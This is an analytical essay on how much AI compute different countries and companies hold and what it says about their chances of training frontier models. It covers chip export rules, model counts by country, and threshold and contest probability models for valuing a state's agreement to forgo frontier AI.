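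The rules on chip sales to China can change quickly, and an American licence isn't always enough. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. Uncertainty over the rules then held up the sales, and in March 2026 Nvidia moved some of its production capacity at TSMC from the H200 to Rubin chips for American customers. The roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be in storage in Hong Kong in November were waiting for Beijing's approval. They have about as much computing power as eight months of Huawei's 2026 output, and letting them in would increase China's end-2025 stock by about 30%.

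## What countries with different amounts of compute have trained

Countries with more compute have generally trained more large models. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, and the best models since 2023 have all been American. But model quality does not closely track compute. China has stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh as much compute as the United States, and Meta fell behind despite having one of the largest stocks of AI chips of any developer.

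### How many models each country has trained

Epoch AI calls a model large-scale if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of such a run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. About 30 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in 100 days if each sustained a fifth of its peak 8-bit rate. By August 2026, Our World in Data listed 20 countries and territories with large-scale models, including Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine.

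Training a model with 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used for GPT-4, would take about 3,000 H100s running for 100 days. Epoch AI had found 33 models above this level by mid-2025. American developers trained 26 of them, Chinese developers four, French developers two and a Saudi developer one. Only American companies are known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. xAI did so with Grok-3, and speculative estimates also put its Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above that level.

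| | Share of world compute | Models over 10^23 FLOP (to September 2025) | Over 10^25 FLOP (to mid-2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP (to December 2025) | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 320 | 26 | 3, two of them speculative | 50 |
| China | About 10% | 169 | 4 | None known | 30 |
| European Union | About 5% | 45 | 2, both French | None known | 1, French |
| United Kingdom | Marginal | 42 | 0 | None known | 1 |
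| South Korea | – | – | 0 | None known | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | 1 | None known | – |

The counts above 10^23 FLOP are from Epoch AI. The last column is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts models that Epoch AI selected because they advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or were widely cited.

The British figures depend on how one classifies Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's Gemini models under both countries. By that count, Britain would share credit for six of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, although Google owned the chips.

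China has trained more than half as many models as the United States above 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth as many above 10^25, and none known above 10^26. Its share of models is close to its share of compute only for the larger runs. Part of the correlation between compute and large runs is trivial, because a country can train many small models on modest hardware but needs thousands of chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of notable models in each year and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it.

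Model counts that set no minimum for training compute are less useful for judging which countries could reach the frontier. South Korea produced the third most notable models in 2025, ahead of Britain and France, but one company, LG, made four of its five. Stanford HAI also counts every model in Epoch AI's records, however small, and gets 1,618 for the United States, 849 for China, 229 for Britain, 141 for France and 125 for Canada.

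Totals from different editions of the report are not comparable, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's yearly number of notable models had doubled from 15 to 30, but in the 2026 edition, the number of new models fell in every major region.

The number of public supercomputers in a region is an especially poor predictor of how many notable models it releases. By 2025, Europe and Central Asia had 44 public or partly public AI supercomputers and North America had 41, according to Stanford HAI. But Europe released only two notable models that year.

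The sample is too small to estimate statistically how compute affects success. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP come from 12 developers in four countries, and eight of them are OpenAI's. Models from the same developer are not independent tests, because they share much of the same hardware, staff and methods. If success means producing the world's best model, only one country has succeeded since 2023. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that might be above 10^25 FLOP, including the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance, so China's total of four could easily be too low.

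### What governments have paid for

Most governments that want national AI have bought hardware rather than trained models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index updated in August 2026, tracks 185 government-backed projects with substantial public investment. Of these, 59% are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

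Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. At about $50,000 per Blackwell chip in a server, $300 million would buy around 15,000 H100e, or 2% of what a leading developer used for R&D at the end of 2025. The totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they overstate how much working hardware these countries have.

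As of June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects training models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, and it describes all of them as sub-frontier. Most governments with model projects instead take an open-weight model and train it further on local data, which costs far less. Of the 25 projects that disclose their starting model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Having such a model is weak evidence that a country could train one from scratch, because the original developer did most of the computation.

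Few of the projects were trying to build a frontier model, so the lack of one among the 21 is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by consensusdrift, one of the index's authors, names Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as the countries with projects that aim to train a frontier model from scratch.

### China

China is the best evidence that a country can come close to the frontier with much less compute than the leader. Epoch AI compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It scored 145.1, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which came out that April and scored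 146.8.

The gap may have narrowed since. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months for open-weight models generally. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is probably larger than public comparisons indicate. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, but a percentage difference in scores is hard to convert into months.

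One can ask whether a gap of seven months is what China's compute would lead us to expect. Suppose that capability depends only on compute and that the leader's compute quadruples every year. A developer with a given compute gap then has as much compute as the leader had some time ago:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(4)

China has about a seventh of the American compute, and a sevenfold gap gives a predicted lag of 17 months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by much less than that. But individual projects train models, and a large Chinese developer may have a smaller compute gap than China as a whole. The illustrative gap of 4 for a Chinese project at the end of 2025 gives a predicted lag of 12 months, and the gap of 1.8 for a project that also rents chips abroad gives five months. The observed lag is between these two predictions.

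This check is rough because those gaps are based on guesses about how much compute one Chinese project can get. The formula also leaves out improvements in methods, which should let a follower do somewhat better than it implies.

Some Chinese developers have got remarkable results from small training runs. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and have almost the same score, 139.3 for R1 and 138.7 for Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Grok-3 about 3.5 × 10^26, or almost 90 times as much. (Epoch AI's other list gives 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which would make the difference larger still.)

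The comparison puts Grok-3 at a slight disadvantage because DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering, while the Grok-3 entry appears to be for a version that answers directly. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which also answers directly, used about a hundredth of Grok-3's training compute and scored 136.5, still within the margin of error of Grok-3's score.

The largest known Chinese training runs have not grown much. Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and the speculative estimate for Alibaba's September 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, is 1.5 × 10^25. The largest known American runs grew about tenfold, from 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023 to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. Yet in late 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking was still only about seven months behind American models, a much smaller gap than we would expect if compute in the final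 run determined capability.

These estimates leave out experiments but are fairly strong evidence that the size of the final training run poorly predicts how good a model will be. Some of the Chinese efficiency may depend on copying the leaders, by using their published methods or training on their models' answers. Copying would be less useful to a country that wanted to overtake them.

### South Korea

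South Korea's A.X K1 is a good example of what a capable team can do with a small cluster. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch under a government programme. CNAS lists the model at 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active at a time, and about 10 trillion training tokens. The usual rule for training compute gives:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 60% of what DeepSeek-V3 took, less than a tenth of GPT-4's total and about 1/230 of Grok-3's.

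SK Telecom started the run on 1,024 Nvidia H200s and expanded to 1,536, and the main training took about 73 days. At their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could have done 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the run used between 10% and 16% of their peak performance, compared with about 17% for DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would have cost about $4 million to $5 million.

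A leading developer's R&D fleet at the end of 2025 had around 500 times as much compute as the Korean project had at its peak. SK Telecom would have needed more than ten times as many chips to match even GPT-4's training compute in 73 days.

A.X K1, which took only about four months from start to finish, is decent evidence that South Korea has engineers who can complete a large run. It doesn't show the most South Korea could do, because the government supports several competing consortia and SK Telecom had to find its own GPUs. But combining a few clusters of this size would still leave a more than 100-fold gap.

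### France

France has come closer to the frontier than any other middle power with its own developer. Epoch AI estimates that the Paris company Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large in early 2024 and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2 later that year. The second figure equals the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* reports that Mistral Large cost about $41 million to train, while xAI spent $107 million on Grok-2.

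Mistral then had trouble keeping up. Its Medium 3 model, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released seven months earlier and 12 points below o3, which was then a month old. As its name suggests, Medium 3 wasn't the largest model Mistral could have trained, so its score may understate what the company could do.

consensusdrift still considers Mistral the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the United States and China. Several government projects had built on its models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. But the index records no new project of this kind between February 2025 and the end of the year, while Alibaba's Qwen gained one every quarter.

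In late October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The parameter count alone is not enough to estimate how much compute the training took. Qwen3-Max is about the same size, and a speculative estimate of its training compute, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is lower than the figure for Mistral Large 2.

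Raschka's comparison in December still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best model with downloadable weights, about three months behind the best closed models, so Mistral's Large 4 was presumably more than three months behind. Mistral might be good enough for a state that only wants to stay within a year of the frontier, but its models are much weaker evidence that a French developer could match the leaders.

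### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE is one of the two largest investors in the CNAS index but has no frontier model. Most of its planned chips were not running in time to train anything, so this doesn't show that a country needs more than hardware. One of the UAE's larger working systems, an Oracle-run government cloud in Abu Dhabi, has just over 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to CNAS. That is around 10,000 H100e, or a little over 1% of a leading developer's R&D fleet at the end of 2025, and the system also has to run government services. The much larger Stargate UAE is for OpenAI.

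The UAE's best-known recent model is K2-Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in September 2025. consensusdrift points out that they built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, months after Stargate UAE was announced. This let them do useful work without a large training run, but most of the training compute behind the model was Alibaba's.

The UAE had arguably been closer to the frontier two years earlier, with rented chips. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei et al., 2023) describes how Falcon-180B was trained from scratch on up to 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a fifth of GPT-4's total. Its developers considered it one of the three best language models in the world. Those A100s were equivalent to about 1,300 H100s, which was enough to get fairly close to the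 frontier in 2023, but a cluster several times larger was far too small by 2025.

Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, trained a model called Metabrain using more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the total at 1.1 × 10^25, the same as for Mistral Large. Aramco has not become a leading AI developer, so completing one training run of a given size is weak evidence that a state can reach the frontier.

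### xAI and Meta

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of compute. Comparing American companies with one another removes some of these differences, because they recruit from the same labour market, buy from the same chip suppliers and follow the same laws.

xAI is the clearest case of a newcomer catching up with a lot of hardware. It was founded in 2023 and used an estimated 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2 in 2024. Grok-3 took roughly 12 to 15 times as much about half a year later. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above o3 and well within the margin of error. A two-year-old company had drawn about level with the leaders.

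xAI seems to have used chips to make up for inexperience, given how much more compute Grok-3 took than DeepSeek-R1 for a similar score. This worked, but not for long. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month after Grok 4 came out, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November. By 2026, after SpaceX had absorbed xAI, it was renting chips to Anthropic and Google. One explanation is that the chips had become worth more to its rivals than to its own researchers.

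Meta fell behind in training compute. Its Llama 3.1-405B took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, the same as GPT-4o. In mid-2025 Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI preliminarily estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 had already used about seven to nine times as much. Open-weight developers had also begun to prefer other models. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* cites an annual industry report's finding that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama.

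Meta's frontier lab probably had more compute than xAI at the end of 2025, and Meta could have moved more chips there from advertising and social media. Its problem must have been mostly something other than compute, such as its choice of methods, its staff or the priority it gave to frontier models.

Both companies had far more compute than any middle power's project. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers with plenty of chips can get very different results, but it doesn't help much to judge whether a developer with 50,000 H100e could succeed. xAI is also an exceptional case that people remember because it succeeded. Inflection, another American start-up, trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

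### Correlation and cause

So far, a large amount of compute looks necessary to lead the world in AI. Every developer that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been an American company, and the leading ones have very large fleets of chips. The nearest exception is DeepSeek-R1, which briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models were never less than four months behind. No developer has yet led the field with a small fleet, but one such case would change this conclusion.

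Once a developer has a reasonable amount of compute, it is much less clear how far having more causes success, because money could produce both. The World Bank reports that the United States accounts for 62% of all notable AI models ever created and more than 73% of the funding for AI start-ups. In 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web. That money pays for researchers, data and failed experiments as well as chips. A state given a large fleet of chips without the budget to use it should therefore expect worse results than a company with the same number.

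Talent could have a similar effect, since investors are more willing to buy chips for a team they expect to succeed. The United States has the most AI researchers and developers, although Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. But talent without hardware hasn't been enough either. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, according to Stanford HAI, but in mid-2025 neither had a model on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

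Successful models also help developers get more compute. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and customers and investors paid for much of that growth because the earlier models were good. Comparing fleets and models at the end of 2025 would therefore overstate the effect of compute on success. It would also make middle powers' prospects look worse than they would be if someone gave them the chips.

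The best test would be a change in a country's compute unrelated to the quality of its developers, and American export controls on China come closest. They have probably left China with many fewer chips than its companies would have bought, and its models were still only seven months behind on average. But nobody knows how far behind they would have been without the controls. If Chinese developers would otherwise have matched the leaders, seven months is a substantial effect. Chinese companies also partly avoided the controls by renting chips abroad and using smuggled ones.

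More chips would probably help most where a capable team already exists. SK Telecom's consortium completed its training run at close to DeepSeek's efficiency and could plausibly use ten times as much hardware. Meta's experience suggests that more chips help much less when a developer's main problem is not a shortage of them.

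## Turning a compute gap into a probability

A compute gap makes success less likely but does not rule it out, as China's developers have shown. A government weighing an offer to give up frontier AI still needs at least a rough estimate of its chances.

### Published forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a list of countries' odds of training a frontier model. The closest thing is an expert survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses from April to June 2026. Respondents moved a slider between 0, meaning two or three actors would be able to build frontier systems, and 100, meaning dozens would. The paper counts 46% as expecting capabilities to stay concentrated and 54% as expecting them to spread. Only 10% answered between 40 and 60.

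These percentages are weaker evidence about countries than they appear. The two groups are divided at the middle of the slider, so an answer of 45 counts as concentration even though nobody defined how many actors 45 represents. An actor can also be a company, so three American labs would fill every place in the concentrated world. The result also depends on who answered. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over, the largest age group, expected concentration, compared with 57% of those aged 35 to 64.

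The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, included a more useful question about the landscape in 2035. The options ranged from an American–Chinese duopoly far ahead of everyone else to five or more actors at or near the frontier. Brandt and Segal don't discuss the answers in their summary, but even the answers wouldn't give any one middle power's chances.

Forecasting sites have asked mostly about China, and the forecasts vary enormously with the wording:

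- On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, drew a forecast of 83% from 136 people. The question resolved as yes in May 2024.
- Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) stood at 81% and resolved as yes within five weeks.
- On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the chance that the media would report a Chinese training run above 10^26 FLOP before 2027 was 73% in May 2026.
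- Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 8% in the same month. A Chinese model would have to top a public ranking based on users' votes, and a tie wouldn't count.

China's chances can therefore be 8% or more than 80%, depending on what counts as success. The two Metaculus questions resolved as yes while Chinese models were at least four months behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's index, so they can't have required China to match the leader.

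RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether an American or a non-American entity will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus in mid-December 2025 was 81% for an American entity and 55% for a non-American one, with all other countries counted together. But 10^27 FLOP is only twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year from then, a 10^27 FLOP model would have about a seventh of the leading model's training compute by the question's closing date.

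Fixed compute thresholds get easier to pass every year, so a state could train a model above one and still be years behind the frontier. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030.

Other forecasts are about who will be first. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. That leaves 26% for all other developers, including American ones. The only odds for a list of countries come from Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, which gives the United States 38%, China 22%, Singapore 6%, and Britain and India 5% each. The winner is the first country whose economy grows by more than 30% a year because of AI. A small trading economy might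 reach that rate using foreign models, which probably explains why Singapore is ahead of the EU.

Some of these forecasts have few participants and become outdated. In September 2025, the median forecast from 24 people on Metaculus was that the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries would differ by 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2030, with a range up to 3.4 × 10^26. The largest known American and Chinese runs already differed by about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

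Scenario models describe how states might compete but don't give their odds of reaching the frontier. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a deliberately qualitative model of how chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers limit a country's AI power, and how a rival could attack each of them. Europe 2031 forecasts regional shares of compute but not the chance that any region trains a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that small and middle powers cannot train models at the leaders' pace, which implies very low odds, but they don't give a figure.

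Even a well-organised group of experts might not narrow the range much. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where participants estimated the chance that a US government project would be the first to build a certain kind of advanced AI, assuming it was first built in the United States by 2035. They saw data on who had developed earlier technologies, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. Their average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%.

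### The threshold model

Without a published forecast, one has to estimate the probability from the compute gap. All the worked numbers from here on are illustrations of how the models behave, and their inputs are often guesses.

The threshold model separates the chance of having enough compute from the chance of using it well:

odds = P(enough compute) × P(success if enough) + P(too little compute) × P(success anyway)

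The last term is there because some developers do much better than their hardware would suggest, as DeepSeek did with R1.

The first probability depends on the compute gap expected at the target date and on how wrong that estimate could be. Errors in compute tend to be multiplicative, since an analyst is about as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by a factor of two. It is therefore natural to assume that the logarithm of the true gap follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the logarithm of the estimate. The state has enough compute if the true gap is 1 or less, which gives:

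P(enough compute) = Φ(−ln(gap) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The spread, σ, combines the uncertainty about the state's future usable compute with the uncertainty about the future threshold. If σ is ln 3, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true gap is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, and if σ is ln 6, within a factor of 6.

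A state with an estimated gap of 10 and a σ of ln 3 is 2.1 standard deviations short, because ln 10 is 2.30 and ln 3 is 1.10. About 2% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Estimated gap | σ = ln 2 | σ = ln 3 | σ = ln 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28% | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
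| 100 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

The spread, σ, matters as much as the gap. For a state with a gap of 10, raising σ from ln 3 to ln 6 increases the chance from 2% to 10%, so two analysts who agree on the state's compute gap could still differ fivefold in their estimates of its chances. To get the same increase with σ fixed at ln 3, the state would have to cut its gap from 10 to about 4. Halving σ has the same effect as squaring the gap.

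More uncertainty raises a state's chance of having enough compute only if the state is expected to fall short. A state expected to have three times the threshold has an 84% chance of having enough if σ is ln 3, but a 73% chance if σ is ln 6.

### How large σ should be

If errors about the state and the threshold are independent, their variances add:

σ² = σ(state)² + σ(threshold)²

Suppose the state's future compute is uncertain by a factor of 2.5 and the threshold by a factor of 2. The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3.2, close to the ln 3 case. This uncertainty should grow with the length of the forecast. If the threshold might rise either 2.5-fold or fourfold a year, the two projections differ by a factor of 2.6 after two years and 6.6 after four.

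Policy adds more uncertainty. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that looser American export rules could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. But many of the chips involved were reportedly still stuck in Hong Kong in November.

The two errors may not be independent, though, because a chip shortage would hold back both the leaders and the state. If the errors in the illustration have a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor falls from 3.2 to 2.3, and the chance of closing a tenfold gap falls from 2.3% to 0.3%. Shortages that slow the leaders may therefore do little to improve followers' odds.

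The formula is least reliable for very large gaps. It treats a state's compute as the result of many small multiplicative errors, but a state that goes from 10,000 chips to a million usually does so through one decision, such as a huge public programme or an American licence. It is better to estimate the chance of that decision separately than to include it in σ.

### Frequencies from the historical record

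One could skip the model and count how often comparable attempts have succeeded. This avoids guessing at σ, but the sample is small and someone has to decide which attempts are comparable.

None of the 21 from-scratch projects that CNAS counted had reached the frontier by June 2026. That doesn't make the probability zero, so a standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 23, or about 4%. But few of those projects were aiming for the frontier. Only four countries had projects that were, and applying the same rule to those countries gives 1 in 6, or about 17%.

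Neither figure is very reliable. Most of the 17% comes from the correction, and the four countries' projects have barely started, so it is too early to judge whether they will fail. The frequencies also mix different permitted lags behind the best model. If success means coming within a year of the best model, China has clearly succeeded and France arguably has too. The record is more useful for setting the two success probabilities in the threshold model than for replacing the model.

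### A contest for the lead

A contest model treats frontier AI as a prize that only one state can win. Each state's chance depends on its share of the compute:

chance of winning = (own share)^r ÷ sum of (each state's share)^r

The exponent r measures how strongly compute decides the outcome. At r = 1, a state with a tenth of the total compute has a 10% chance of winning. If r is higher, the state with the most compute has a better chance than its share of compute, and if r is zero, every state has the same chance.

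For illustration, give the United States 72% of world compute and China 10%, and divide the remaining 18% equally among nine other states.

| | Share of compute | Chance if r = 0.5 | Chance if r = 1 | Chance if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 35% | 72% | 97% |
| China | 10% | 13% | 10% | 2% |
| Each of nine others | 2% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |

Nobody has measured r for national AI projects. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated that a competitive research sector using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. It also cites a finding that compute explained 71% of the variation in performance on the ImageNet test. Both results suggest that compute matters a lot, so r is probably well above zero, but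 neither shows how a country's share of compute affects its chance of leading.

American models have led since 2023, which is slightly better evidence for a high value of r. If 2023, 2024 and 2025 were three independent contests with the shares above, the United States would win all three 37% of the time at r = 1 and 93% of the time at r = 2. But the leader in one year has a large advantage in the next, so the three years are closer to one observation than to three independent ones.

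The Polymarket price of 8% for China corresponds to an r of about 1.2. With that value, though, the nine smaller states would together have about a 10% chance of leading, which seems too high because they have hardly any developers that could do it.

The result also depends on who counts as a competitor. Suppose that r = 2 and that five American developers, each with a fifth of the American compute, compete separately against a single Chinese project. China's chance rises from 2% to 8.5%, although each country's total compute is unchanged. If China's compute is also divided equally between two developers, their combined chance is about 4.5%. Treating developers as the competitors is more realistic, because they compete more directly than states do, but it requires data on how each country's compute is divided.

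Even a perfect contest model would give only the probability that a state leads, not the probability that it reaches the frontier. In such a model, each new competitor lowers everyone else's chances, whether or not it affects their ability to train a good model. For a state that would be satisfied with second place, the resulting probability is far too low.

### China, a rich middle power and a compute-poor state

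The threshold model works for different dates and permitted lags. The illustration below starts from the end of 2025, when the threshold for matching the leaders was about 800,000 H100e. It covers three cases: a Chinese project that also rents chips abroad, with a gap of 1.8; a rich middle power with 40,000 usable H100e and a gap of 20; and a compute-poor state with 2,000 H100e and a gap of 400.

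This projection assumes that each state's usable compute grows 2.5-fold a year, while the threshold rises fourfold a year until the end of 2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that. All three gaps therefore widen by a factor of about 2.6 by the end of 2027 and then stay constant. A state allowed to trail by a year needs 40% as much compute. The value of σ is ln 3 for the end of 2028 and ln 6 for the end of 2030.

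| State and permitted lag | Compute gap | Enough compute, 2028 | Enough compute, 2030 | Success if enough | Success anyway | Odds, 2028 | Odds, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, no lag | 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 60% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| China, one year | 1.8 | 29% | 37% | 90% | 60% | 69% | 71% |
| Middle power, no lag | 51 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 30% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Middle power, one year | 20 | 0.3% | 5% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
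| Compute-poor, no lag | 1,020 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Compute-poor, one year | 410 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two success columns are guesses. China's figures are high because its developers have usually been within a year of the frontier with less compute than the leaders. Anthropic also says Chinese labs have world-class talent and are held back by compute. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with those labs and favours stricter export controls, but the labs' results suggest it is right about their talent.

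The middle power's chance of success with enough compute is lower because it would have to build a team. Leicht argues that a new project would need to hire people from the leading labs, who bring knowledge of unpublished methods. Hiring may stop providing this knowledge as the labs restrict how much each employee knows. A new project would also lack the AI agents that do much of the leading labs' research, and the labs might refuse to sell it theirs. The 30% estimate might therefore be too high by 2030.

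China's estimated chance of reaching the frontier depends far more on how much lag is allowed than on the date. In 2028, it has a 10% chance of matching the leaders and a 69% chance of being within a year of them. By 2030, its chance of matching them rises only to 16%. Most of the 69% comes from a guess that China has a 60% chance of staying within a year even with too little compute. If that guess were 30%, the 69% would fall to 47%, while halving China's compute gap would raise it only to 76%. In this case, research into how followers keep up would improve the estimate more than a better count of chips.

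China's access to foreign cloud computing matters more if the project aims to match the leaders. Without rented chips, it would start with a gap of 4 instead of 1.8, and its odds for 2028 would fall from 10% to 6%.

The model assumes a 1% chance of success without enough compute, and this accounts for almost all of the middle power's odds of matching the leaders. Gaps of 50 and 100 therefore give nearly the same result. At gaps that large, the odds depend on the chance of a breakthrough that makes most of the leaders' hardware unnecessary. There is so little evidence about that chance that an analyst could defend 0.2% or 3% equally well.

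For the compute-poor state, even large errors in the compute estimate don't matter much. If it had ten times the estimated compute, it would still be behind by a factor of about 100. A negotiator can treat its chances of reaching the frontier as close to zero, unless another state gives it a very large number of chips.

The sharp threshold is somewhat artificial. A project with 90% of the required compute is in nearly the same position as one with 100%, but the model puts them in different categories. If the chance of success instead rose gradually with compute, the odds would change most for China, which is near the threshold, and hardly at all for the compute-poor state.

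### Odds if the state tried

The main objection to this approach is that a state's compute is partly a choice. A rich country may have few chips because it never wanted a frontier model, in which case its low odds on present plans would reflect how much it chose to spend rather than its ability. Similarly, many countries without nuclear weapons could have built them.

The middle power in the table could improve its chances by spending $100 billion on hardware that is running by the end of 2028. Blackwell servers cost about $20,000 per H100e in 2026. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the price in 2028 will be about $12,000, so the state could buy roughly 8.5 million H100e. Its gap for matching the leaders would fall from 51 to 3.5. With the same success probabilities as before, its chance of matching them would rise from 1% to 5%, and its chance of coming within a year of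 them would rise from 5% to 26%.

The objection is right about the size of the difference, but the state may not be able to get those chips. The order would be about 9% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, it would need American consent, and the data centres would have to open on time. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe decides to build extra capacity in 2026, but most of it arrives only in 2030 or 2031. If the middle power's $100 billion fleet opened at the end of 2030 instead of 2028, cheaper chips would give it more computing power, but the gap would be 11 instead of 3.5.

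The two kinds of odds can be very far apart. Leicht argues that states could plausibly reach the frontier if they went all in, but doubts that any will. An overall forecast has to weigh both cases:

overall odds = P(tries) × odds if it tries + P(does not try) × odds on present plans

If the middle power has a 10% chance of launching its $100 billion programme, its overall chance of coming within a year of the frontier in 2028 is about 7%.

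### Which odds belong in a bargain

A state that agrees to restraint gives up whatever chance it would have had of reaching the frontier without the agreement. An estimate based on its current plans understates this loss if the state might have changed them. An estimate that assumes the state would have tried to reach the frontier overstates the loss if it never would have tried, or if trying would not have been worth it.

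In the illustration with a permitted lag of a year, the $100 billion programme raises the state's chance of success by about 21 percentage points, from about 5% to 26%. The programme is worth the money only if the state values success at more than about $490 billion. If it values success at $300 billion, a sensible government would stay with its present plans, and the agreement costs it about 5% of $300 billion, or $15 billion. The state shouldn't be compensated for 26% of $300 billion, because it would have had to spend $100 billion to get those odds.

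If success is worth $1 trillion, the state would gain about $157 billion from trying, after paying for the hardware. If it could raise the money and buy the chips, that figure is the better starting estimate of what it gives up by not trying. A government that couldn't get the budget through its parliament may still be unlikely to try.

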